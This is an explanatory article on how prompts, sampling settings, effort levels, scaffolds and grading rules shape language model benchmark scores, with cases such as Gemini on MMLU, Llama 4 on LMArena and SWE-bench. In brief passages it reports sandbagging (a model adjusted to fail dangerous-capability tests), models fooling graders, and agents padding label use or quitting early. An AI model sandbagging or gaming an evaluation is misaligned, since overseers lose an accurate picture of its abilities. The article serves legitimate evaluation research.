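# Default and engineered configurations in language model evaluation

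## What a configuration is and why one model has many scores

Language model evaluation measures what a language model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and grading its answers. Developers publish scores when they release a model, companies compare scores before they buy, and governments consult them to judge risks. A score depends on the evaluator's choices as well as the model, though readers often take it as a fact about the model alone. The evaluator has to word the question, decide how random the model's choice of words will be, set how long it can reason, and find the answer in its output. Together these choices make up the configuration, which is everything an evaluator sets around a fixed model.

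Two evaluators can therefore report different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, ran the same model on the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not tell which ones, because evaluators often leave out the prompt and temperature they used.

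### How a benchmark run works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. The evaluator's software inserts each question into a template that adds instructions, then sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit. A second program then searches the text for the final answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and checks it against the answer key. The score is usually the share of questions the model got right.

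Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, need a longer procedure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The grader can check the state of the environment as well as the model's text. A flight-booking agent might report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

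### The layers of a configuration

The prompt template is the layer closest to the question. It includes the wording around the question, the labels on the options, and the format the model should answer in. A system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or the company that deploys the model, may come before the template. Some evaluators also include sample questions with solutions to show the model what kind of answer they want. Researchers call a prompt with such examples "few-shot" and a prompt without them "zero-shot".

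Sampling settings come next. They govern how the software draws each token, and the best known of them is temperature. For each candidate token *i*, the model produces a raw score z_i. At temperature T, the probability of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z_i/T):

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + exp(z_2/T) + …]

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and suppose for simplicity that only three tokens are in play.

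| Token | Raw score z | exp(z/T) at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z/T) at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 54.60 | 86.7% |
| Sydney | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 7.39 | 11.7% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 1.00 | 1.6% |

Nothing about the model differs between the two temperatures. It ranks the cities in the same order with the same raw scores, yet it names Sydney about one time in four at T = 1 and about one time in nine at T = 0.5. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens, so Canberra's lead over Sydney grows from 2.7 to 1 to 7.4 to 1. As T approaches zero, the leading token takes all the probability. The formula would require dividing by zero at T = 0 itself, so software treats that setting as an instruction to always take the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding. (Even then, the same prompt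 can produce different text on different occasions.)

Two related settings remove the least likely tokens from the list. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9 and T = 1, the software would never draw Melbourne, because Canberra and Sydney already add up to 91%.

Evaluators do not always control these settings. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, gives a temperature range of 0 to 1 with a default of 1. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only the default value of 1. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The request still succeeds without an error message,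 so an evaluator who sets the temperature to zero may report that setting in the methods section even though it had no effect.

Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and a reasoning effort setting controls how much. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic's *Effort*, the equivalent guide for Claude, describes five levels from "low" to "max". Claude also makes fewer and terser tool calls at lower effort. The setting isn't a strict budget, because Claude will still think about a hard enough problem at a low level, only less than it would at a higher one.

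For agents, the next layer is the scaffold, which many sources call a "harness". It is the software that runs a model as an agent, giving it tools, managing its context and controlling when it stops. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A scaffold also brings its own prompts and sampling settings, so swapping scaffolds changes several layers at once.

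Machine limits, which are easy to overlook, include the time allowed, the computer on which an agent works, and the cap on how many tokens the model may produce. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only that cap while testing Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, 92.04% with 512 and 93.18% with 1,024. The low scores came from cutting the model off before it reached an answer. Even at 256 tokens, the cap truncated 59% of the responses.

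Reasoning makes this worse, because hidden thinking usually counts toward the same cap. When Verma turned on thinking with a total cap of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning and accuracy was 8.4%. OpenAI warns developers that a reply can run out of tokens before any visible text appears, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

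A configuration also includes the hosting service, the company whose servers run the model. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), many companies can offer the same model. They may allow different amounts of text, or store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that services may offer the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities" and advises evaluators to record which service they used. This guidance for outside evaluators comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

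The last layer, answer extraction, happens after the model has finished responding. In another experiment, Verma generated one set of answers to the mathematics problems and scored those same answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, requiring a number after a particular marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

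Extraction can also distort comparisons between models, because some models follow formatting instructions better than others. On GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing among four options would earn 25%, Epoch AI recorded averages of 13% to 15% for three older open models. Its grader gave no points to any answer in the wrong format. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes a similar problem in a comparison of three models that had to label 100 short texts by sentiment. The model with the lowest score became competitive once the software extracted labels from its replies, and the remaining differences between the three were not statistically significant. The test was small, but it shows why *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises benchmark designers to check automated answer parsing for accuracy and bias.

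### Three senses of "default"

Testing a model "as it comes" does not avoid these choices, because people use the word "default" for at least three different setups.

One is the interface default, which a developer gets by calling the bare model through its programming interface (API) without changing the optional settings. The default settings vary between models, even within one company. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Anthropic set the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to medium. Someone who compares Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and leaves effort unset is therefore running the newer model one effort level lower. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna default to medium.

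Most people never use an API and instead use the product default, the model as configured in a finished app. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. The prompt can change answers in ways that would affect benchmark results. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared successive versions and found that the one for Claude Fable 5.1 told the model to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise" and, when asked for an explanation, to give a high-level summary unless the person wanted depth. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce this setup because, for current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off.

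Finally, the benchmark default is the setup that a benchmark's maintainers apply to every model. On its benchmarking hub, Epoch AI uses an empty system prompt and each model's API-default temperature. For GPQA-Diamond, it gives no worked examples but asks the model to reason step by step. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Shah and Chaudhari, 2025) observes that Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a benchmarking framework, typically tests models under a single fixed prompt.

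These defaults can conflict. An app may include an instruction to be brief, a benchmark may include one to reason step by step, and a bare API call may include neither. A report that a model was tested "with default settings" is not very informative unless it specifies whose defaults were used.

### One test, four setups

Default settings also differ between implementations of the same benchmark. GPQA-Diamond should be easy to run consistently because the questions and answer options are fixed and the model needs no tools. Its creators released code for running it, but evaluators today generally write their own version inside a larger testing system. Epoch AI compared four public implementations, one from the research group EleutherAI, two from OpenAI and one from the chip company Groq.

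| Implementation | Instructions around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line in the form "Answer:" plus a letter | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
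| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Gives the question and options, then asks for the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq, openbench | Asks for a last line in the form "Answer:" plus a letter, but not for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

OpenAI's two implementations differ in both wording and temperature. Groq's wording is nearly identical to that of simple-evals but omits the sentence asking the model to think step by step. In simple-evals, the system message also depends on the model. Several older OpenAI models get one short sentence, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet get a long prompt. Someone can publish a result from any of the four implementations as "GPQA-Diamond accuracy". However, when Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures on one recent model, it could not distinguish the effect from chance.

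### Which score matters

Evaluators can reject every default and build an engineered configuration, a setup that suits the model and the task. They do this through elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do or tends to do, for example by tuning prompts, adding tools or allowing more thinking time. Too little elicitation can lead to under-elicitation, where a test shows less than the model can do. Elicitation does not have to aim for the highest possible score. NAAIMES defines the goal of elicitation as measuring capabilities at a level relevant to the purpose of the evaluation, and considers it important even when that purpose is to measure typical performance.

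Whether a higher score is more informative depends on its external validity, which is how well the result represents behaviour outside the test. NAAIMES recommends that test conditions reflect the conditions of use as far as practical. Configuration is only part of that, because the tasks may also differ from real work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. An evaluator could copy a company's exact prompt, tools and effort level and still learn little about how the model will perform there.

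There is no settled procedure for making these choices. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

Which configuration's score best predicts what happens in use also depends on who is using the score. A person using a phone app gets whatever setup the company has chosen. A software firm building its own agent picks the prompt, tools and effort level, and may spend months refining them. A government institute worried about cyberattacks has to consider an attacker who would work just as hard on the configuration. All of them may be looking at the same published score for the same model.

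## The case for testing models as they come

The simplest approach is to test a model as people receive it. Most users open an app or call an API and leave the settings alone. A score that depends on a prompt they will never write, or on 32 attempts at every question, describes a system they don't use. Usage data can show whether most users do keep the defaults. If they do, a default configuration should best predict what an ordinary user will get.

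Testing models as they come also makes them easier to compare. Someone choosing between two models wants to know which is better, so the tests should differ only in the model. If both get the same prompt, scaffold and grading rule, a difference in their scores must come from the models, how well each suits that setup, or chance. When each model gets its own setup, some of the difference may come from the work that went into the setups, and readers usually can't tell how much.

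Tuning also lets evaluators choose a flattering result. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports only the best score hasn't made anything up, but that score is higher than a typical prompt would produce. The temptation is greater when the evaluator also sells the model. Fixing the setup before anyone sees a result removes that choice.

The last reason is practical. A plain setup costs little to build, and other people can repeat it.

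### Who works this way

Several standard tools follow this approach, including HELM, which uses a single fixed prompt. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness packages many benchmarks in one program, so evaluators can run many models through the same code. For coding agents, mini-SWE-agent is a deliberately simple scaffold that works with models from different companies. Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold like this usually sufficient for comparing models. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", which means adjusting the setup to raise the score on that particular test. To measure the limits of what models can do, however, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code.

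A simple shared scaffold also lets outsiders add their own results. Datacurve publishes a leaderboard for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* describes an independent run of MiniMax-M3, which was not on the leaderboard, with mini-SWE-agent and the model's default settings. The model solved 13.3% of the tasks, which would put it between GLM-5.1 at 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10%.

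Developers sometimes make the same choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of how often models cause misaligned outcomes while operating a computer. OpenAI ran its own model and competitors' models in the same generic scaffold "for a fair comparison".

### How choosing the best result inflates a score

Suppose a company submits N versions of a model to a test and publishes only the highest score. Each measured score β̂_k combines the version's true ability with some luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the consequence for two or more versions whose scores vary at all:

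E[max(β̂_1, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

On average, the best of several scores is higher than a single score would have been, because picking the winner also picks good luck.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether a company could raise its score by submitting identical copies of a model and publishing only the best result. The test used Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was smaller than the margin of error on either score, about 20 points. A company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points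 by luck.

A margin of that size implies a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, publishing the better score from two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds about 22. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. Those variants were probably not identical, so some of the gain from choosing among them would have reflected real differences in performance.

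Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena called their framing misleading and replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. That reply doesn't answer the statistical point, because the released model's score can still include the luck that got it selected. A later rule in Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does more to address this. As of April 2026, a model that a company first tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough new votes after release. Those votes are free of the bias because nobody used them to select the model.

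When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, the average score of OpenAI's gpt-oss model ranged from 74% to 80%. An evaluator who was free to choose the settings could publish the 80%, even if it was higher only by chance.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it compared two models that had been tested with different setups. The benchmark was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the benchmark's creators estimated at 89.8%. They attributed the result to a "new benchmark approach to MMLU". On its product page, Google put the 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4% and noted in a footnote that the evaluations used different prompting techniques.

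GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five sample questions. For Gemini Ultra, Google had the model write out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough attempts agreed on an answer, the software used that answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. Google had chosen the agreement threshold using a separate set of questions.

The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), has results for both models under both methods.

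| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoned attempts, with a fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| Five sample questions in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Google's product page took Gemini's score from the top row and GPT-4's from the bottom row, which gave Gemini a 3.6-point lead. Gemini leads by about 2.7 points in the top row, and GPT-4 leads by about the same margin in the bottom row. This supports the complaint about comparing models under different setups. It also counts against the idea that a uniform setup settles which model is better, because each row uses the same setup for both models and the two rows give opposite rankings.

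Supporters of default testing can at least argue that the bottom row was closer to what people could use. In *Gemini 1.0*, the blogger thezvi wondered when Google would build the multi-attempt method into its chatbot so that users could switch it on.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that anyone could download Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the version Meta had released. In a response reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and faulted Meta for not making this clearer. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's matches. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these matches were consistently longer and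 more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental". But readers were not told that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

A fixed prompt would not have prevented the confusion, because Meta had substituted a different model. The case supports a broader rule that evaluators should test what people will receive. Companies that offer a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. They can still choose a system prompt, which leaves some room for tuning.

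### Coding scores in September 2026

In about a week at the start of September 2026, four companies announced models with DeepSWE scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, argues that these figures look like a ranking but did not come from one controlled experiment, and that the companies disclosed only part of the conditions. The top three scores are also within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks if the benchmark has 113, as the software company Vellum reports.

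The companies took the scores in their comparison tables from several sources. Google used competitors' self-reported scores unless it noted otherwise, and Meta used its own tests, public leaderboards and other developers' announcements. Several of OpenAI's comparison figures match Anthropic's exactly, which Marie takes as strong evidence that OpenAI took them from Anthropic.

Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test conditions are the same. But a company may give its new model the latest scaffold and the highest effort setting, then compare it with older scores that competitors got at lower effort. Some companies try to limit this. In its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier model, Meta promised to use the highest effort setting for every model and to report whichever was more favourable, a competitor's own score or Meta's reproduction.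 For coding and agent benchmarks, though, Meta relied on self-reported scores where they existed.

Marie's comparison of the launch tables shows how much scores with the same label can differ. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* adds a detail about grading by giving two scores for OSWorld, a test of computer use.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% with partial credit, 31.4% without |
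| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench in both Anthropic's and Meta's tables, although Meta's scores are roughly twice as high. But comparing scores across the tables can change the order. Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3, which is slightly below its own figure for Opus 5 but nearly twice Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.

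Meta's table lists an effort level for each model but no scaffold. Muse Spark 1.3 ran at "max" and its predecessor at "xhigh", so part of the rise from 55.0% to 75.4% on DeepSWE may come from the extra effort. Customers could not buy the "max" configuration when Meta published the scores. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reported that Meta was holding it back for more safety testing.

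### Uniform does not mean neutral

The most serious objection to a single setup is that it may suit one model better than another. The two MMLU methods, for example, favoured different models. Shah and Chaudhari re-tested HELM's benchmarks with tuned prompts because of this concern.

The API format used to reach a model can also affect its score. Many evaluators send requests to every model in OpenAI's ChatCompletions format, because almost every hosting service accepts it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from using its newer Responses format instead. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports scoring 23 percentage points higher with its own interface than with the common format on tau-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated users. Using the common format for both developers' models would treat them alike but lower MiniMax's scores far more.

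Scaffolds raise a similar problem because some developers train a model and a scaffold together. In an announcement that Willison quotes, Meta says it "co-trained" Muse Spark 1.2 with its coding tool, Muse Code, so that the model would perform best in that pairing. Testing the model in mini-SWE-agent instead takes away a pairing that Meta's customers can use.

Models tested under the same setup are sometimes scored in different ways. *MMLU-SR* (2024) gave GPT, Gemini and Llama models five sample questions each, describing this as "ensuring a standardized comparison". But the GPT and Gemini models had to write out the letter of their answer, so they could lose marks for bad formatting. Llama 3 could not, because the software scored it by the probability it assigned to the options.

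A fixed setup may fit some models badly, but everyone can inspect it, and nobody chose its errors to make a particular company look good. When developers tune the setup for their own models, they nearly always raise their scores. Evaluators can also average over several fixed prompts to reduce the effect of any one prompt's wording. The case for a fixed setup is weaker when developers know it in advance and train for it, because its errors then benefit whoever prepared most.

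### Which default, and for how long

The case for defaults also combines the aims of representing ordinary use and comparing models, which can conflict. An evaluator should test the finished product to represent ordinary use, but should use a benchmark default to compare models, and that default may not resemble any product. In OpenAI's computer-use test, for example, the generic scaffold left out protections that Codex and ChatGPT Work users normally get.

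One model can also come in several modes. According to *Life After Llama*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the original Muse Spark in "thinking" mode at 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Meta reported 58% in "contemplating" mode. The DeepSWE leaderboard lists some models at "xhigh" or "max" effort and others at "medium". Evaluators usually treat each setting as a separate entry. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records GPT-5.1 and "gpt-5.1-high" separately, as it does copies of an image model on different hosting services.

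A company can also change a product's defaults without renaming the product. Willison noted in 2025 that GPT-4o had received "another update in ChatGPT". OpenAI then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available through the API, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. A score for "ChatGPT's default" from before either change was measured on a version of the product that no longer exists.

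Defenders can reply that evaluators should date every score and repeat the test, which takes little work because the setup is simple. This works best with an API, where some companies offer dated versions of a model, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Apps rarely offer this option, so once a company has replaced an app's default, outsiders can test the new one but can't recheck the old score.

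## The case for testing models at their best

Default tests show how a model performs for people who leave the settings alone, but software firms and attackers tune them. Supporters of testing models at their best therefore use an engineered configuration. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could show with better elicitation.

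### Failure is weaker evidence than success

A model that completes a task in a test has the ability to complete it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats such a success as conclusive and calls it a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that fails may lack the ability, but the evaluator may also have cut it off too early or given it a broken tool. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the evaluator's effort to get the model to do it.

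Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have some ability or lack it. With a crude setup, a model that has the ability passes the test 30% of the time, and a model that lacks it never passes. A pass settles the question. After a fail, the probability that the model has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 41%

which is not much lower than the 50% the evaluator started with. If a careful setup raises a capable model's pass rate to 90%, a fail brings the probability down to 9%. A negative result is only informative if the evaluator has worked on the setup.

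A pass isn't conclusive if the model can pass without the ability, for example because the answers leaked into its training data or because it fooled the grader. If a model without the ability passes 10% of the time for such reasons, a pass with the crude setup raises the probability that the model has the ability to only 75%. Leaks have affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems taken from public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

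Published research often draws broad conclusions from minimal setups. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. When an article reports a failure without disclosing this, readers can't tell whether changing the setting would have fixed it. Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't know whether any particular finding would change with a newer model or a better setup.

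### When an underestimate costs more

The case for strong elicitation is most persuasive for dangerous abilities. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, gives several reasons to do more than test a model "exactly as-is". People can modify a model whose weights are public or stolen. Even without the weights, the users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in a test, and active elicitation makes that harder to hide.

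The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 20 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger, p, satisfies 20p > 1 − p, which is true when p is above about 5%. In the earlier example, a model that failed under the careful setup still had a 9% chance of having the ability, so an evaluator with those numbers should still want safeguards.

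Some developers have added a safety margin. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers requires state-of-the-art elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices.

### Gains made after training

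Setups also improve after a model's release, so a test of today's default may understate what people will do with the model next year. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short round of extra training).

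To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each one into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an improvement, and reaching that score without it would take compute C′. The compute-equivalent gain is then C′/C.

In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model working alone, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The method therefore improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the second model took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering each question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

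Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The estimates are rough, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that make their methods look good. One estimate was equivalent to a 1,200,000-fold increase in training compute, and they call some of the results in that set "implausibly high".

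Many models now come with abilities that were add-ons in 2023, such as reasoning step by step and using tools. A test of a bare model in 2023 would have missed much of what people later did with language models. But developers delivered many of those gains in new models, so users often got them by switching models rather than by improving the setup around an old one. The argument from future improvements is therefore strongest for models with public weights, which people can keep improving after the developer turns to newer models.

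### Agents that stop too early

An experiment from 2026 shows how large the elicitation gap can be for recent agents. Its tasks come from *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, by the research group Fulcrum. An agent has to write a prompt that makes another model produce poems a judge will score highly. The judge is a model that follows a rubric the agent can't see. The agent tries a prompt, gets scores for some poems and revises the prompt. Each score uses up one "label" from a fixed budget. The software then tests the agent's last prompt on new poem topics and scales the result by the gap between the scores of a prompt written without guidance and one written with the rubric in view.

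Fulcrum found that agents left part of their budget unused by default. In a June 2026 follow-up study, the group tried general ways to improve the agents' performance, mainly with Claude Opus 4.6. In an addition to the prompt, the group told the agent that a near-perfect score was possible and that about 4 on the judge's scale was far from the best, and advised it to test different hypotheses and run controlled comparisons. The group also tried four scaffold changes, which had different effects at the largest budget of 10,000 labels.

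| Change to the scaffold | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| After each submission, tell the agent to work harder | In 13 of 15 runs, declared that they had run out of useful ideas or reached a plateau |
| Unlock the final test only after the agent has spent 95% of its labels | Used up labels by scoring existing prompts again in large batches |
| After each submission, hand the work to a fresh agent with a summary and the saved files | Kept experimenting for longer and reached some of the highest scores |
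| Shorten the agent's context every 40,000 tokens | Also kept experimenting and reached some of the highest scores |

The longer prompt and the handoff to a fresh agent together roughly doubled the score at every label budget, partly because the agents used more compute. The prompt didn't make agents use more labels, but they reasoned more about each one, and at the 10,000-label budget they used about 1.3 times as many tokens as unprompted agents. At the 1,000-label budget, where agents already used most of their labels, the methods that reset or shortened the context used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the prompt alone.

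The prompt also told the agent what was achievable. The researchers knew that a near-perfect score was possible, which someone working on an unsolved problem usually wouldn't know. For GPT-5.5, adding only the sentences about what was achievable raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412, while a long instruction to try hard, with no reference to the task, didn't help. The researchers also compared methods on the same five judges they used for the main result, which could favour the winning combination, but scores rose for each judge.

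### SWE-bench Verified since 2025

The best-known measurement of an elicitation gap, now out of date, comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. The model could run commands and Python code and edit files, with a limit of 50 messages. It solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues note that top scaffolds often allow more compute and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests.

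They then forecast scores for January 2026 with low and high elicitation. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and OpenAI's February 2026 analysis report actual scores from around that time. The Vals AI evaluation uses mini-SWE-agent and gives models only a command line.

| Setup | Forecast for January 2026 | Actual score around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.4% (Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) |
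| Best reported result | 87% | 80.9% |

The actual gap was less than five points, compared with a forecast of 33. Models had become much better at working with simple tools, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out recent advances in reasoning. Under the low-elicitation forecast, models would not reach 90% until January 2028. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in the simple scaffold, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models.

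Leaks make it hard to know how much of this rise reflects ability. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found that 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests or descriptions with flaws so serious that it considered the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones, and remembering the original fixes would help with those.

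An elaborate scaffold doesn't always produce the best score. Vals AI measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% in a simple scaffold and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in the simple one and 76.4% in Codex. However, the simple scaffold cost two to three times as much per task. The gap between scaffolds is small on SWE-bench Verified but may be larger on other tests. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7's scores on a test of general assistant tasks differed by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds.

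### When to stop looking for something better

The search for a model's best performance has no natural end point. A model's ability is its highest true score across all possible configurations, but an evaluator can try only some of them. The highest true score among those tried may be lower than the model's ability but can't be higher. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it couldn't confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had, because small changes to the scaffold still brought large gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

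METR's guidelines use the reasons a model fails to decide when evaluators can stop improving its setup. Some failures are "spurious", such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and evaluators should fix all of these. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall in between, where a change would help with one kind of task but might hurt performance on others. Evaluators can stop once they have fixed the spurious failures and dealt with either all the major types of failure or the five most important ones. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score.

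The guidelines also allow evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That makes sense for estimating risk, but the resulting score is partly a prediction of what a repaired setup would achieve. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them.

Cost is another obstacle, but finding the most a model can do doesn't always require a large benchmark. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that evaluators need many tasks only to get a reliable average. With only a few, a person can watch each attempt and step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, such as a CAPTCHA or a server failure. The result shows what the model can do with that help, but not how often it would succeed alone.

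### Tuning without inflating the score

The argument that the best result is a lower bound applies to true scores, but measured scores can be too high, partly because choosing the best of several results also selects for luck. Tuning can also cause overfitting. If an evaluator rewrites a prompt to prevent the failures a model made on a test, the new prompt may work only on those questions. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the project description of the simple scaffold that Vals AI used, dismisses some other agents as "overfitted research artifacts".

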